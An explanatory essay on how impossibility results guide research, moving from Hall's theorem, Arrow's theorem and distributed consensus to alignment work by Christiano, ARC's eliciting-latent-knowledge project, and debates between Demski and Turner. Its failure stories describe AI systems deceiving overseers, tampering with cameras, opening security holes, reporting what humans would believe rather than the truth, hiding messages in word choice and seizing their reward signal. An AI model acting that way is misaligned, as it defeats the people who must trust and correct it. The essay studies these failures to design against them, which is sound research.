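# Using impossibility results to guide the search for solutions to hard technical problems

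## What does an impossibility result say, and what does it leave open?

An impossibility result is a proof that no method meets a stated goal under stated assumptions. In 1837, Pierre Wantzel proved that no straightedge-and-compass construction can trisect every angle. Physicists call their impossibility results no-go theorems. By 1989, computer scientists had proved more than a hundred about distributed systems (groups of machines or programs that work together, each with only a partial view of the whole), including a famous one about machines that must agree on a value when one of them may crash. These proofs ended some searches. They have also helped researchers find solutions, because a proof that one kind of method fails identifies fairly precisely what they can rule out.

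The same questions come up in AI alignment, the attempt to get an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. Alignment researchers mostly want an aligned system that is also competitive, meaning nearly as capable and cheap as the unaligned alternatives. This requirement is demanding, but developers who find an aligned system too slow or expensive can build an unaligned one instead.

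### A model, a goal and constraints

Every impossibility result combines a model of the world, a goal, and some constraints on what counts as a solution. In Wantzel's theorem, the model is plane geometry, the goal is a procedure for cutting any angle into three equal parts, and the constraint is that the only tools are an unmarked ruler and a compass. Changing any of these reopens the question. Lipton (2009), in *Are Impossibility Proofs Possible?*, points out that a ruler with two marks on it is enough to trisect any angle, and so is a piece of string. Narrowing the goal can also make it achievable, since the original tools can trisect a right angle. These examples are consistent with Wantzel's theorem, which rules out only a procedure that works for every angle with the original tools.

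*Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem* (2026) defines a no-go theorem in physics as an argument that a set of physically motivated assumptions conflicts with certain predictions of a theory, so at least one assumption has to be dropped. The proof doesn't determine which, and people usually drop the assumption they trusted least beforehand.

*No-Go Theorems* (Dardashti, 2021) divides an impossibility result into five parts: the goal, the framework of the proof (such as pure mathematics or one particular physical theory), the physical assumptions, the mathematics that represents those assumptions, and any well-supported background assumptions that the result would otherwise violate. Most of these fit under "model" in the coarser scheme, but separating them helps reveal assumptions that would otherwise go unnoticed. For example, a 1967 theorem about merging two kinds of symmetry in particle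 physics listed five explicit conditions, but the choice of algebra was not among them. The theorem seemed to end attempts at the merger until several groups achieved it using a more general algebra.

### Hall's theorem, with four applicants

A hiring problem small enough to check by hand has all of these parts. Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev apply for four jobs, at an archive, a bakery, a café and a depot. Each accepts some of the jobs and refuses the rest. The model is the list of who accepts what. The goal is to give all four people a job. The constraints are that each person takes one job, each job goes to one person, and nobody takes a job they have refused. On Tuesday, Chloe no longer accepts the depot but now accepts the bakery.

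| Applicant | Accepts on Monday | Accepts on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | bakery, café | bakery, café |
| Ben | bakery | bakery |
| Chloe | café, depot | bakery, café |
| Dev | archive, depot | archive, depot |

Monday's lists have a solution, in which Ben goes to the bakery, Ana to the café, Chloe to the depot and Dev to the archive. Tuesday's lists have no solution. Trying all 24 ways of assigning the four jobs would show this, but a much shorter argument also proves it. Ana, Ben and Chloe now accept only two jobs between them, so one of the three must go without.

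Philip Hall proved in 1935 that a problem of this kind can fail only when some group of applicants has too few acceptable jobs. Take any group W of applicants, and let N(W) be the set of jobs that at least one member of the group accepts. A full assignment exists if and only if |N(W)| ≥ |W| for every group W, where the bars mean "the number of". On Tuesday the group {Ana, Ben, Chloe} has three members and two acceptable jobs, so the condition fails. One direction of the theorem is obvious, since three people can't fill two jobs. The other direction, which is harder to prove, says that whenever no full assignment exists, some group violates the condition. Anyone can then prove that the task is impossible by naming that group.

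To see why, suppose the manager has put Ana in the bakery, Chloe in the café and Dev in the archive. Ben, who wants only the bakery, has no job. Ana could make room for him by moving to the café, but only if Chloe left it. On Monday, Chloe also accepts the depot, which is free, so she can move there, Ana can take the café and Ben can take the bakery. On Tuesday, the only other job Chloe accepts is the bakery, which the manager has already considered, so there are no moves left to try. Ben, Ana and Chloe accept only two jobs between them, the bakery and the café, so one of them must go without. The manager's failed search has therefore identified the group that makes a full assignment impossible.

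That group is an *obstruction*: a reason, proved or only argued, why a class of possible solutions (here, all of them) must fail. It also helps identify repairs. The manager could persuade any one of Ana, Ben or Chloe to accept either the archive or the depot, or the bakery could hire two people. Persuading Dev to be more flexible would not help, nor would a second vacancy at the depot. Alternatively, the manager could settle for placing as many applicants as possible. The maximum is exactly three of the four, because the worst-off group is short by one job.

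Persuading Ana changes the model. Hiring two bakers drops a constraint, and settling for three placements lowers the goal. These last two changes produce *relaxations*, weaker versions of the problem made by dropping an assumption or lowering the goal. Dardashti points out that a theorem that rules out one goal need not rule out a lesser goal included in it. Placing four people would include placing three, but a proof that four can't be placed is no evidence that three can't be.

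Impossibility does carry over from an easier goal to a harder one. If nobody can place three, nobody can place four. People who prove such theorems therefore choose the easiest version of the goal and the most generous set of tools they can manage, so that the result also rules out everything harder.

### How far a theorem reaches

The hiring problem was invented to match its model exactly. With real problems, there is always a question of *scope*, meaning which real systems and goals a theorem's assumptions apply to. Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually halt. Yet Lipton notes that many programs halt for obvious reasons (a program whose only loops have fixed bounds must finish), and that Byron Cook at Microsoft had good success with a tool that looks for ways a program could hang the operating system. Lipton tentatively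 suggests that Turing's result may not matter for most of the programs people care about.

Freeborn, Gilton and Mitsch (2023), in *Haag as a How-To Theorem*, work through a messier example. In the mid-1990s, the US Forest Service had to plan land use for a proposed oil and gas lease in the Shoshone National Forest. It had to involve the oil company, local industries and government units, all of whom ranked the alternative plans differently. Combining their rankings seems to call for a voting rule. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no voting rule can turn every possible collection of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking while also following unanimous preferences, letting no one person dictate the result, and comparing any two options independently of what people think about a third.

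The Forest Service continued with participatory planning anyway, and Freeborn and colleagues say this produced more sustainable plans. They compare a theorem's assumptions to the dials of a combination lock. Arrow showed that one setting doesn't open the lock, which leaves all the other settings to try. One dial is the assumption that stakeholders might rank the plans in any order. The legal framework for environmental impact statements tends to put the plans in a natural order. Freeborn and colleagues argue that, when it does and the number of voters is odd, some plan will beat each of the others in a majority vote.

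This repair needs a condition that they don't spell out. Besides the plans being arranged along a line, each stakeholder must like plans less the further they are from a favourite in either direction. Someone who preferred both full drilling and no drilling to any compromise could bring the problem back. But the Forest Service can check whether its stakeholders have such preferences, which makes this a far better question to work on than whether fair collective choice is possible.

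Freeborn and colleagues also make what seems a more important point, that the Forest Service needed a plan stakeholders would regard as fair enough not to challenge. It did not really need a voting rule with Arrow's properties to get one. A theorem can prove a technical goal impossible even when the purpose behind that goal can be achieved another way.

Impossibility results differ in how much room they leave for a solution. Freeborn and colleagues contrast Arrow's theorem with Bell's, which rules out a large class of explanations of quantum correlations in terms of hidden local properties. Bell's theorem leaves fewer things to adjust, because nobody can change the correlations that physicists measure, whereas a government agency facing Arrow's theorem can change its decision procedure.

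### Lower bounds, barriers, counterexamples and failed attempts

People use the word "impossible" for several kinds of bad news, and they differ a lot in how much they rule out.

A *lower bound* is a proof that any solution must use at least a stated amount of time, memory, communication or other resource. Lynch (1989), in *A Hundred Impossibility Proofs for Distributed Computing*, counts lower bounds as impossibility results, which is reasonable because they prove that nobody can do the task with less. Her earliest example comes from Armin Cremers and Thomas Hibbard in the 1970s. Two processes (running programs) share a resource that only one may use at a time, and they coordinate through a single shared variable. If fairness doesn't matter, the variable needs only two possible values. If every process that asks must eventually get its turn, two values are too few, as Cremers and Hibbard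 proved, but they found a solution that uses three.

Their proof considers several short runs in which the processes make requests and take steps in different orders. Because the variable has only two possible values, it must hold the same value at the end of many of these runs. Some pair of situations then looks identical to process 1 even though it should act differently in each. For instance, process 2 might be using the resource in one situation, so process 1 must wait, and idle in the other, so process 1 must go ahead. Lynch found that all of the hundred-odd proofs in her survey rest on the idea that a process that sees the same thing in two runs will do the same thing in both.

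The bound also depends on the goal. It stays at two values with no fairness condition, but rises to at least n + 1 for n processes if there must be a fixed limit on how often one process may overtake another.

A *barrier* is a proof that a given family of proof techniques cannot settle a question, and complexity theory has several. A barrier restricts how the question can be settled but leaves the answer as open as before.

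A *counterexample* is a single case in which a proposed solution or claim fails. It refutes one proposal, but not similar ones unless somebody can show that they share the defect. Counterexamples can also refute claims of impossibility. Lynch and two colleagues had proved that no protocol can deliver messages reliably over a channel that loses packets if it has both a limited stock of packet labels and a cap on the number of packets that each message needs in the best case. The cap looked like a technicality, and Lynch and others were trying to prove the theorem without it when another group produced a protocol that uses a limited stock of labels and no cap. The protocol is useless in practice, because it needs more and more packets for each later message, but it showed that the theorem does not hold without the cap.

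A long record of failed attempts does not prove that a problem is impossible to solve. People have multiplied numbers for about 4,000 years with the usual method, which takes on the order of n² steps for two n-digit numbers. *Multiplication is easier than you might think* recounts that the Soviet mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov reasoned that somebody would have found a better method by now if one existed. He conjectured at a Moscow seminar in 1960 that n² was the limit. Anatoly Karatsuba, a 23-year-old student in the audience, refuted the conjecture in a week, according to Scientific American. His method splits each number in half and multiplies the halves with three multiplications instead of the usual four, then does the same for each of those smaller multiplications. The long record was probably a poor guide partly because his method is faster only for long numbers, which few people ever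 had to multiply by hand.

The lack of an impossibility proof is also weak evidence that a problem can be solved, at least in some fields. In *Building a Theory of Distributed Systems*, Lynch (2025) writes that impossibility results are very hard to prove for ordinary sequential algorithms, and are feasible for distributed ones only because each process has to act on local information. So a field may have no impossibility theorems because a great deal is possible, or because nobody knows how to prove them.

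### What the proofs are good for

In her 1989 survey, Lynch asked what good impossibility results are, given that they don't let computers do anything new. Her most obvious answer is that they tell people when to stop trying to devise or improve an algorithm. But she thinks most system developers will keep trying to do the impossible thing even after they have seen the proof, because their goals are somewhat flexible. If they can't guarantee a result, they may be happy with one that holds with sufficiently high probability. The theorem still changes what they can honestly claim, since a developer who knows of it has to describe more exactly what the system achieves.

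This is an experienced researcher's impression, and she offers no survey of developers to support it, but it fits how theorists have behaved. Lynch lists several randomized algorithms that researchers devised to get around limits others had proved for algorithms without randomness. Lipton offers a similar rule: after a proof that no method of type X can solve a problem, researchers should look carefully at methods outside X. He is also suspicious of how people decide which methods belong to X, often based on anecdote or personal experience.

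Lynch argues that the precision comes from the nature of the proofs. An impossibility proof has to cover every possible algorithm, so its author must say exactly which algorithms are allowed and what counts as success. Somebody who has an algorithm can present it and may get away with being vague about the problem it solves. Before Cremers and Hibbard, Lynch says, Edsger Dijkstra and others had published a series of algorithms for sharing a resource, each for a slightly different problem, and the algorithms were hard to compare.

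Getting the problem statement right usually takes several tries. If the system must keep granting a resource but users don't have to return it, the task is trivially impossible because one user can keep the resource forever. If the system may stop processes from making requests, an algorithm can trivially meet the requirements by never allowing any.

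## How do researchers alternate between building solutions and breaking them?

Mathematicians can also need several tries to state a theorem correctly. The philosopher Imre Lakatos described this process in *Proofs and Refutations*, published as articles in 1963–64 and as a book in 1976. Most of it is an imagined conversation between a teacher and his students about polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces. In the 1750s Leonhard Euler noticed that for a polyhedron with V corners, E edges and F faces, V − E + F = 2. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2.

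The teacher proves the formula with an argument by Augustin-Louis Cauchy. The teacher imagines that the solid is hollow and made of thin rubber, cuts out one face and stretches the rest flat on a table. The flat network has one face fewer, so the teacher needs to show that V − E + F = 1. The teacher draws diagonals across the faces until they are all triangles. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, which cancel out. The teacher then removes the triangles one at a time, from the outside inwards. Each removal takes away either one edge and one face, or two edges, one corner and one face, so the total stays the same. The last triangle has 3 corners, 3 edges and 1 face, and 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

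The students then find solids that don't fit. One is a picture frame, which has a hole through the middle. It has 16 corners, 32 edges and 16 faces, and 16 − 32 + 16 = 0.

One response is to redefine the terms so that a picture frame no longer counts as a polyhedron. Lakatos calls this "monster-barring". It saves the formula, but the next strange solid will need another definition, and nobody has learned why the formula failed. Another response is to restrict the claim to solids that seem safe, such as convex ones, which have no dents or holes. The restricted claim is true but leaves out too much. A cube with a pyramid-shaped pit in one face isn't convex, yet it has 9 corners, 16 edges and 9 faces, so the formula still works.

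Lakatos prefers to go back to the proof and find the step that breaks. The picture frame won't stretch flat after one face is removed, because it has a hole. So the theorem should cover only polyhedra that do stretch flat once they lose a face. This condition keeps the dented cube and excludes the frame because the proof fails for it. Other counterexamples break other steps. A small cube sitting on top of a large one gives 16 − 24 + 11 = 3, because the top of the large cube is now a ring, and one line drawn across a ring doesn't cut it in two. The theorem therefore also needs to exclude polyhedra with ring-shaped faces. The students now know much more about what the formula depends on than when they only had a proof.

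Computers run a version of this loop in counterexample-guided program synthesis. Suppose a computer has to write a program that returns the larger of two numbers, x and y. It first guesses "return x". A checker searches for an input that makes this program fail and finds x = 1, y = 2. The computer then tries "return y", which handles that input, but the checker finds that it fails on x = 2, y = 1. The next program has to handle both inputs, so the computer tries "if x is greater than y, return x; otherwise return y". The checker finds no input that makes this program fail, so the search ends.

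The loop can also prove that a task is impossible. If the only programs allowed are "return x" and "return y", those two inputs rule out both. They are an obstruction that anyone can check, like the three applicants who accept only two jobs between them.

Researchers with an open problem rarely have a checker like this, but they can still alternate. Lynch wrote in her 1989 survey that she and her colleagues often worked on an impossibility proof until they got stuck, then on an algorithm until they got stuck again. She warned against working only on the proof, because the task might turn out to be possible.

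### Christiano's procedure

Paul Christiano (2021), in *My research methodology*, applies the same approach to AI alignment. He tries to think of an alignment algorithm that might work, then a plausible story about how it fails. He most wants to avoid what he calls egregious misalignment, in which an AI strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. Under the *worst-case standard*, he rejects an algorithm if he can tell any plausible story, even an unlikely one, in which it leads to egregious misalignment or isn't competitive.

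The standard is very demanding, and Christiano accepts that it may be impossible to meet. But he thinks it could make some parts of the research easier. Thinking of one story in which an algorithm fails is usually quicker than finding out how it behaves in practice. He can also work with simple or extreme cases, since the algorithm is supposed to handle those too. And an algorithm with no plausible failure story has a good chance of working even if he is wrong about what future AI will look like. He guessed that there was a 25–50% chance of finding one, partly because he thinks theoretical problems surprisingly often turn out to have either a solution or a clear reason why there isn't one.

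What he does next depends on where he is stuck:

| Where things stand | What Christiano does |
|---|---|
| He has a class of algorithms and no failure story for it | Looks for a story that defeats the whole class |
| He can't find such a story | Adds detail to the algorithm, which makes it easier to attack |
| He has a precise algorithm and still no failure story | Implements it and sees how it works |
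| Every algorithm he has looks doomed | Designs a new one around the known failures |
| He can't think of a new one either | Adds detail to the failure stories, to see whether they are consistent |
| He has many failure stories and no new algorithms | Tries to combine them into one story about why alignment might be impossible |

Christiano calls the combined story a second "victory condition". It would be an obstruction, though probably one supported by argument rather than proof. He hopes it would show what makes alignment hard, for example by identifying facts about the world that any working method would have to rely on.

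When a failure story contradicts something he believes about the world, he can state that belief as an assumption and reject every story that violates it. This resembles Lakatos's preferred response, because the assumption becomes part of the claim, where others can see and question it. It could also become monster-barring if he adopted assumptions only to avoid giving up a favourite algorithm.

A commenter on Christiano's post points out that his method has the same logical form as program synthesis. The researcher wants a proposal that is safe in every plausible world. A checker for small programs can prove that no counterexample is left, but Christiano can only fail to think of one. At best he expects convincing arguments for safety rather than a proof, plus some years in which people look for a plausible failure and don't find one.

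### Three rounds

In Christiano's first algorithm, an AI learns to predict what its cameras will show if it takes various actions. People watch and rate the predicted videos, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the AI then looks for plans that would get high ratings.

In the failure story, the AI has a better predictive model of the world than the people rating the videos. Some plans gain influence in ways the raters can't see. For example, a plan might change configuration files to create a security hole and send a harmless-looking email that recruits an outside attacker. The AI could use this influence to hack the cameras and show a fake scene that looks better than any real outcome. The AI picks this plan because it searches for whatever will look best. Christiano thought something like this was pretty likely eventually, but far from certain. Under his standard, a plausible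 failure was enough reason to look for another algorithm.

Christiano next considers iterated amplification, which trains AI assistants to help people evaluate plans by breaking hard questions into easier ones. The assistants might point out the security hole. But suppose the AI learned its model of the world by searching through an enormous number of models, and this search doesn't break into pieces that an assistant could handle. The resulting model predicts things that happen off screen, such as what code is running on a computer in another room. These predictions are valuable enough that developers who refuse to use the model aren't competitive, but those who use it can't see the off-screen facts, and the AI may again choose a plan that hacks the cameras. He thinks related proposals, including debate between AI systems, may fail in the same way.

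Imitative generalization is meant to solve this. Developers search for a model that people can understand, with help from assistants, and use to predict the same videos, instead of letting the AI learn a model that nobody understands. In Christiano's failure story for this approach, the best model describes the world atom by atom. People need all the facts about atoms to predict the videos, but they don't need facts about how atoms relate to the things they care about. The search leaves those facts out because they make the model more complicated without improving its predictions. People end up with a model that predicts the videos very well, but they still can't tell whether somebody has hacked the camera.

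Christiano then takes the builder's side and finds a mistake in this story. A computer can't run a detailed simulation of a world that contains the computer itself, so an AI can't predict everything atom by atom. But the problem still arises if the AI's model merely uses concepts that are more basic than human ones, or just unfamiliar. He decides that this version could probably happen and goes back to improving or replacing imitative generalization.

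Another commenter asked why people wouldn't just notice that they could learn nothing from the model about the things they cared about, and have the AI look for a different one. They might, and that would avoid the disaster. But they would give up the model that makes the best predictions, so they would probably still have a competitiveness problem.

### The diamond in the vault

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, took up this problem. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how to train an AI to report facts that its predictions depend on but that the cameras don't show. They call this problem ELK and split the research between two roles. A *builder* proposes a training method, and a *breaker* describes a situation in which it fails. The builder must then argue that the situation is impossible, argue that the method would work in it,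 or propose a new method.

Their example is a vault that contains a diamond and has many locks, sensors and machines, all operated by an AI. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show. People judge the predicted videos, and the AI looks for actions that lead to videos they like. Many action sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One of them might let a thief take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. People watching the predicted video would see what looks like a safe diamond, even though the predictor has to represent the theft somehow to correctly predict what the camera shows afterwards.

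Christiano and colleagues therefore add a *reporter*, a part of the AI that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions in ordinary language. The obvious way to train it is to ask it questions that people can confidently answer, and to reward correct answers. The hope is that the reporter will also be truthful when people don't know the answer.

The breaker's reply is that two very different reporters would do equally well in training. The *direct translator* finds the predictor's information about the diamond and puts it into human terms. The *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after watching the video, and says that. Asked whether the diamond is in the vault, they would answer as follows:

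| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view of the camera | No | No |
| A thief takes it and fools the camera | No | Yes |

People can only label situations they understand, so the training examples all look like the first two rows. Nothing in them favours the direct translator. If people sometimes label an example wrongly, training will favour the human simulator, which makes the same mistakes.

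The breaker has to describe a clear failure so that the game doesn't turn into an argument about what it means to know something. The AI must understand the question, its answer must be plainly wrong, and it must have the information to give a better one. For example, an AI meets these conditions if it predicts exactly how a fake diamond will look on camera and then says that the real diamond is there.

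#### The builder's next proposals

The builder could try to get better training examples by having a person operate the vault, try to trick the people watching, and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could discover. The operator uses number 9, but an observer thinks only of 12, 17 and 90, and so sees nothing wrong. A reporter that copies the observer would get this example wrong, so training should now favour the direct translator.

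The breaker answers with a more careful human simulator. It uses only human knowledge, but it checks all hundred weaknesses, so it catches the operator's tricks whenever the predictor has enough information to reveal them. It therefore performs as well in training as the direct translator. The vault's AI might later use an attack based on a fact about transistors that no human knows. The careful simulator would miss it and report that the diamond was safe.

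The builder can respond by having AI assistants teach people more science, so that the operator can use such attacks too. Christiano and colleagues assume, in the builder's favor, that the assistants are honest and competent. The breaker objects that training a neural network to predict how proteins fold may take far less computing power than training one that can also explain why they fold that way. If the same is true of the vault, developers will be left with facts they don't understand unless they use much more computing power for the assistants than they used for the predictor.

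These replies led Christiano and colleagues to conclude that better examples were probably not enough, and that training would have to reward or penalize how the reporter computes its answers. One idea uses the order of the predictor's calculations. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and puts up a fake screen, which later tears. The predictor can calculate that the diamond is gone before it calculates what the camera will show at the end. The direct translator can answer at that point, but the human simulator also needs the later calculations, because its answer depends on whether people will see the tear. So the builder penalizes reporters that depend on late calculations.

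To break this proposal, Christiano and colleagues imagine a more careful thief, who tampers with the camera first and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. After the tampering, the predictor may not yet have computed whether he will steal the diamond, but it's already clear that people will believe the diamond is safe. A reporter can then save time by answering as soon as it has computed either the truth or what people will believe. The penalty therefore makes things worse, because the reporter answers that the diamond is safe.

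Not every proposal failed so clearly. Christiano and colleagues also considered penalizing reporters that use a lot of computation, and couldn't rule out that some clever set of training questions would make answering truthfully take the least computation. They were fairly hopeful overall. Christiano gave about a 50% chance that ELK has a worst-case solution, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year.

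### The prize contest and ARC's later work

In early 2022 ARC invited other people to play the builder. *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered between $5,000 and $50,000 for a proposal, and listed the features that ARC's existing counterexamples relied on. A proposal could win without solving ELK if it survived those counterexamples, so that ARC would need a new one to break it. ARC also told entrants that the breaker would usually assume "you get what you train for", meaning that the AI does whatever scores best in training, even if that isn't what its developers wanted.

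ARC received 197 proposals, according to its *ELK prize results*. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, a total of $274,000. Nobody won $50,000, which ARC had reserved for promising ideas that it hadn't already considered. ARC was surprised by how good the submissions were, but most explored approaches it already knew about.

One winner, Sam Marks, proposed that a reporter's answers shouldn't change abruptly when the world changes only a little. For example, in a series of thefts, a thief might put up a fake screen in 1 second, then half a second, then a quarter, and so on. On the tenth attempt, the screen goes up between two frames of the video. The ninth and tenth attempts are nearly identical, so the direct translator gives the same answer for both. The human simulator reports nine thefts and then switches to reporting that the diamond is safe.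 Penalizing such abrupt changes should favour the direct translator.

ARC's counterexample was a predictor that stores its information as sentences. Adding "not" to a sentence is a small edit that can greatly change the world the sentence describes. With this predictor, small changes to the stored information can also change the direct translator's answers a lot, perhaps more than the human simulator's.

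The largest group of winners proposed rewarding the reporter when its answers helped another AI with some task, since truthful answers should contain more useful information. ARC replied that a reporter could hide information in its choice of words. Some entrants responded by restricting the possible answers and checking that they were consistent with each other. The reporter could still send information by making up answers about things that nobody can observe, like events on the far side of the moon. Entrants could exclude irrelevant questions like these, but people most need to know whether somebody has tampered with the camera, and that can be just as unobservable. ARC acknowledged that this counterexample needed a further pessimistic assumption about the world, so it awarded prizes for the proposals that the counterexample defeated.

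ARC hoped to make significant progress by the end of 2022, either towards solving ELK or towards a clear sense of why it is hard. It doesn't seem to have announced a worst-case solution or a proof that none exists. Its research has moved to more mathematical questions. It released a paper about how to assume that quantities are unrelated until there is a reason to think otherwise, a problem it called central to its approach to ELK at the time. A visitor's account, *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), describes a further shift to what ARC calls the matching sampling principle.

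The principle is a conjecture. The summary of *Low probability estimation*, a talk by ARC's vice-president of research, Jacob Hilton, describes it this way: if random sampling can estimate some quantity, a method that examines the system's structure should be able to estimate it at least as well. For example, developers might want to know how often an AI will cause a catastrophe. They could run it a million times and count the failures, but if it fails once in a billion runs, they will probably see none. They would like to calculate the rate from the AI's internal structure instead. ARC's plan, described in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, is to build an estimator that the AI can't fool, then train the AI until its estimated rate of catastrophe is acceptably low.

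This work is still far from handling a case like the diamond in the vault. In 2026 ARC and AIcrowd, a company that runs machine-learning contests, launched a competition to improve ARC's estimates for small, untrained neural networks with random weights. In a post on its own website, ARC describes 2025 as its fastest year of conceptual and theoretical progress since at least 2022. In *returning to arc*, its executive director calls the research an ambitious bet and describes a plan to spend six months pushing it forward.

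### When is a failure story good enough?

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, liked the general method but asked Christiano how he knew when a failure story was convincing enough to go back to building. His example was iterated amplification. People had said early on that it would struggle with tasks like translating between two languages when each helper knew only one of them. Shah thought Christiano's later argument about off-screen facts was mostly a clearer version of this objection, and asked why Christiano had taken so long to change his mind.

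Christiano answered that he treats a story about how an algorithm might fail as plausible until somebody shows that it isn't, and he didn't think there had ever been a time when he couldn't tell one about iterated amplification. Until 2017 he had hoped that iterated amplification would work without too many big changes. His views were no longer changing quickly, partly because he had moved to applied work. He also said that there is no clear line between making big changes to an algorithm and replacing it. His answer suggests that the procedure is less orderly in practice than a list of states and moves implies.

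Shah's deeper worry was that a low bar might let the breaker win every time. He illustrated this with a general failure story in which developers train an AI but forget to consider some situation. The AI learns a rule that works in every situation they did consider, and the rule fails when the forgotten one comes up. It's hard to see how any algorithm could rule this out, which raises the question of why researchers should keep building.

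Christiano said that he starts from stories like this and then adds details: what the AI learned, why it did well in training, and what about the new situation makes it do something terrible. Often the story stops being plausible when he adds them. If it remains plausible, he eventually accepts it. He can't specify every one of an AI's billions of parameters, so he has to judge when to stop. Shah agreed that this was reasonable but doubted that he could do it himself without Christiano's intuitions.

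The contest gives some evidence on whether other people can work this way. ARC admitted to many fuzzy judgment calls and to slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest, so Shah's concern was real. But many entrants arrived at ideas that ARC had already considered, which suggests that they understood the game fairly well, at least when they had a detailed report and a list of counterexamples to work from.

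### Demski's rules for the breaker

Abram Demski (2022), in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, thinks it's better to see the builder and breaker as cooperating to find a plan that works. The builder's job is to argue that a plan is safe, using as few assumptions as possible, each stated clearly and made as plausible as possible.

The breaker can show that an assumption is doubtful by describing a plausible situation in which it's false, or expose a gap in the argument by describing a situation in which every assumption is true and the plan still ends badly. Demski also wants breakers to choose counterexamples that rule out as many similar proposals as possible. A breaker who thinks a whole plan is doomed should try to show that before objecting to details. If the only objections are small and technical, the plan may be sound enough to be worth stating more precisely. Technical objections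 are still useful when the breaker vaguely suspects that the plan is doomed but can't find a larger flaw.

Demski warns people not to mistake counterexamples for predictions. For example, alignment researchers often ask what would happen if an AI took control of its reward signal, which they call wireheading. Demski claims only that rewards can't rule this out, because an AI that wants to do the task and an AI that wants the reward signal may behave identically in training. Someone trying to break a plan that relied on AIs wireheading should likewise ask what happens if the AIs don't.

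Demski thinks the game can be played without the worst-case standard. A builder can argue that a plan will *probably* work, and the breaker then has to show that failure is too likely. Suppose the plan needs at least one coin to land heads, and the breaker objects that all the coins might land tails. With ten coins, the chance of this is 1 in 1,024, which may be too high if failure would be a catastrophe. The chance is negligible with a billion coins, so the builder should state how many there are. The breaker can still use an unlikely counterexample if it suggests many others like it, because together they may be too likely to ignore.

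This seems like an improvement for plans that developers intend to use. They have to choose something, and a plan with one very unlikely failure could be the best they have. But it requires estimating probabilities, and nobody has a good way to estimate how likely a future AI is to store its knowledge as sentences. Christiano's standard avoids that problem by rejecting the plan whatever the probability.

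### Does the breaker push research into a corner?

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, objected in the comments on Demski's post that even this version could mislead researchers. Each time the breaker raises a speculative danger, the builder designs around it. After enough rounds, the builder is exploring a small, contorted part of the space of possible solutions, and may have given up simple methods because of problems that would never have come up.

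Turner's example also involves a diamond. Developers first train an AI to predict and imitate ordinary data, then reward it for approaching a diamond. The breaker objects that the AI might learn to care about the reward process instead of the diamond. Turner conjectured that after the first stage of training the AI has a concept of diamonds but no detailed model of its own training. Early rewards would then strengthen its interest in diamonds, and it might never come to care about the training process. He wasn't sure this was right, but he thought researchers should examine the concepts inside a partly trained AI and watch how rewards change them, to find out when it is. In his experience, researchers instead tended to conclude that simple reward training wouldn't work and move on to something more complicated.

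Some of ARC's own work looks like this. For its contest, ARC listed counterexample features for entrants to imagine: a predictor that is arbitrarily large but has a short description, facts that people could understand only with more computing power than the developers can afford, and tampering that no later action would reveal. A proposal had to work when all of these were true at once. Entrants could argue that the features were impossible or contradicted each other, but they couldn't win by showing that the combination was unlikely.

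Demski replied that Turner's conjecture was the sort of argument a builder is supposed to make. A counterexample should make a line of research seem less promising, but researchers who get stuck elsewhere should return to that line. He suggested that people who treat counterexamples as final are applying the method badly. He also said that when the breaker identifies a testable assumption, the builder can test it next.

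Turner accepted much of this. He had been criticizing the game as he remembered people playing it, and he agreed that most of his point was about the neglect of experiments. They still disagreed about how much experiments can show. Demski admitted to a bias against them, because he doesn't see how to generalize with high confidence from today's AIs to much more capable ones. He argued that a large enough network might already contain the beginnings of an AI that cares about the reward process, and that training would then have to remove those beginnings. Turner expected early training to favour simpler concepts, and thought that Demski's argument would count equally against every possible training method.

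Experiments on current systems could at least show whether Turner's conjecture holds for them and at what size it starts to fail. Researchers would be more likely to use the results if the breaker had recorded which assumption each counterexample depended on. Then, if a test shows that an assumption is false, the builder can return to the simple method everyone had abandoned.

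## How can a proof of impossibility show where to look next?

When a proof shows that a task is impossible under stated assumptions, researchers can look for where the proof uses each assumption and ask which ones they could drop in their own problem.

### Agreement when one machine may crash

A bank transfer may change records on several computers, which must either all record the transfer or all discard it. Each computer starts with a value, 1 if it is ready to record the transfer and 0 if it isn't. The computers then exchange messages until they settle on one value. Computer scientists call this the consensus problem.

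Getting computers to agree on a decision is simple if nothing goes wrong. But when one goes silent, the others can't tell whether it has crashed or is just slow. They may wait forever if they wait for it, but if they go ahead, it may come back and decide the opposite.

Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985) that no protocol can always avoid both problems. They assumed that:

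- each machine is deterministic, so its next step depends only on its own state and the message it receives;
- every message arrives eventually, but it can take any length of time and other messages can overtake it;
- machines have no synchronized clocks and no way to detect a crash;
- at most one machine crashes, but it can do so at any moment.

They made the task easy in other ways. The network never loses or corrupts messages, and a faulty machine stops rather than sending false messages. The goal is also modest. At least one machine must eventually decide, no two machines may decide differently, and 0 and 1 must both be possible outcomes. The last condition excludes a protocol that always chooses 0.

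A state is *undecided* if the machines could still end up with either 0 or 1, depending on which messages arrive first and whether a machine crashes. The proof shows that some starting state is undecided, and that an unlucky order of messages can keep the system undecided forever.

Suppose three machines choose 0 if they all start with 0 and 1 if they all start with 1. Changing their starting values one at a time gives the states 000, 001, 011 and 111. If each of these states had a fixed outcome, the outcome would have to switch somewhere, say between 001 and 011, which differ only in the middle machine's value. But if the middle machine crashes before it sends anything, the other two have the same information in both cases, so they must make the same decision. Therefore at least one of the two states has no fixed outcome.

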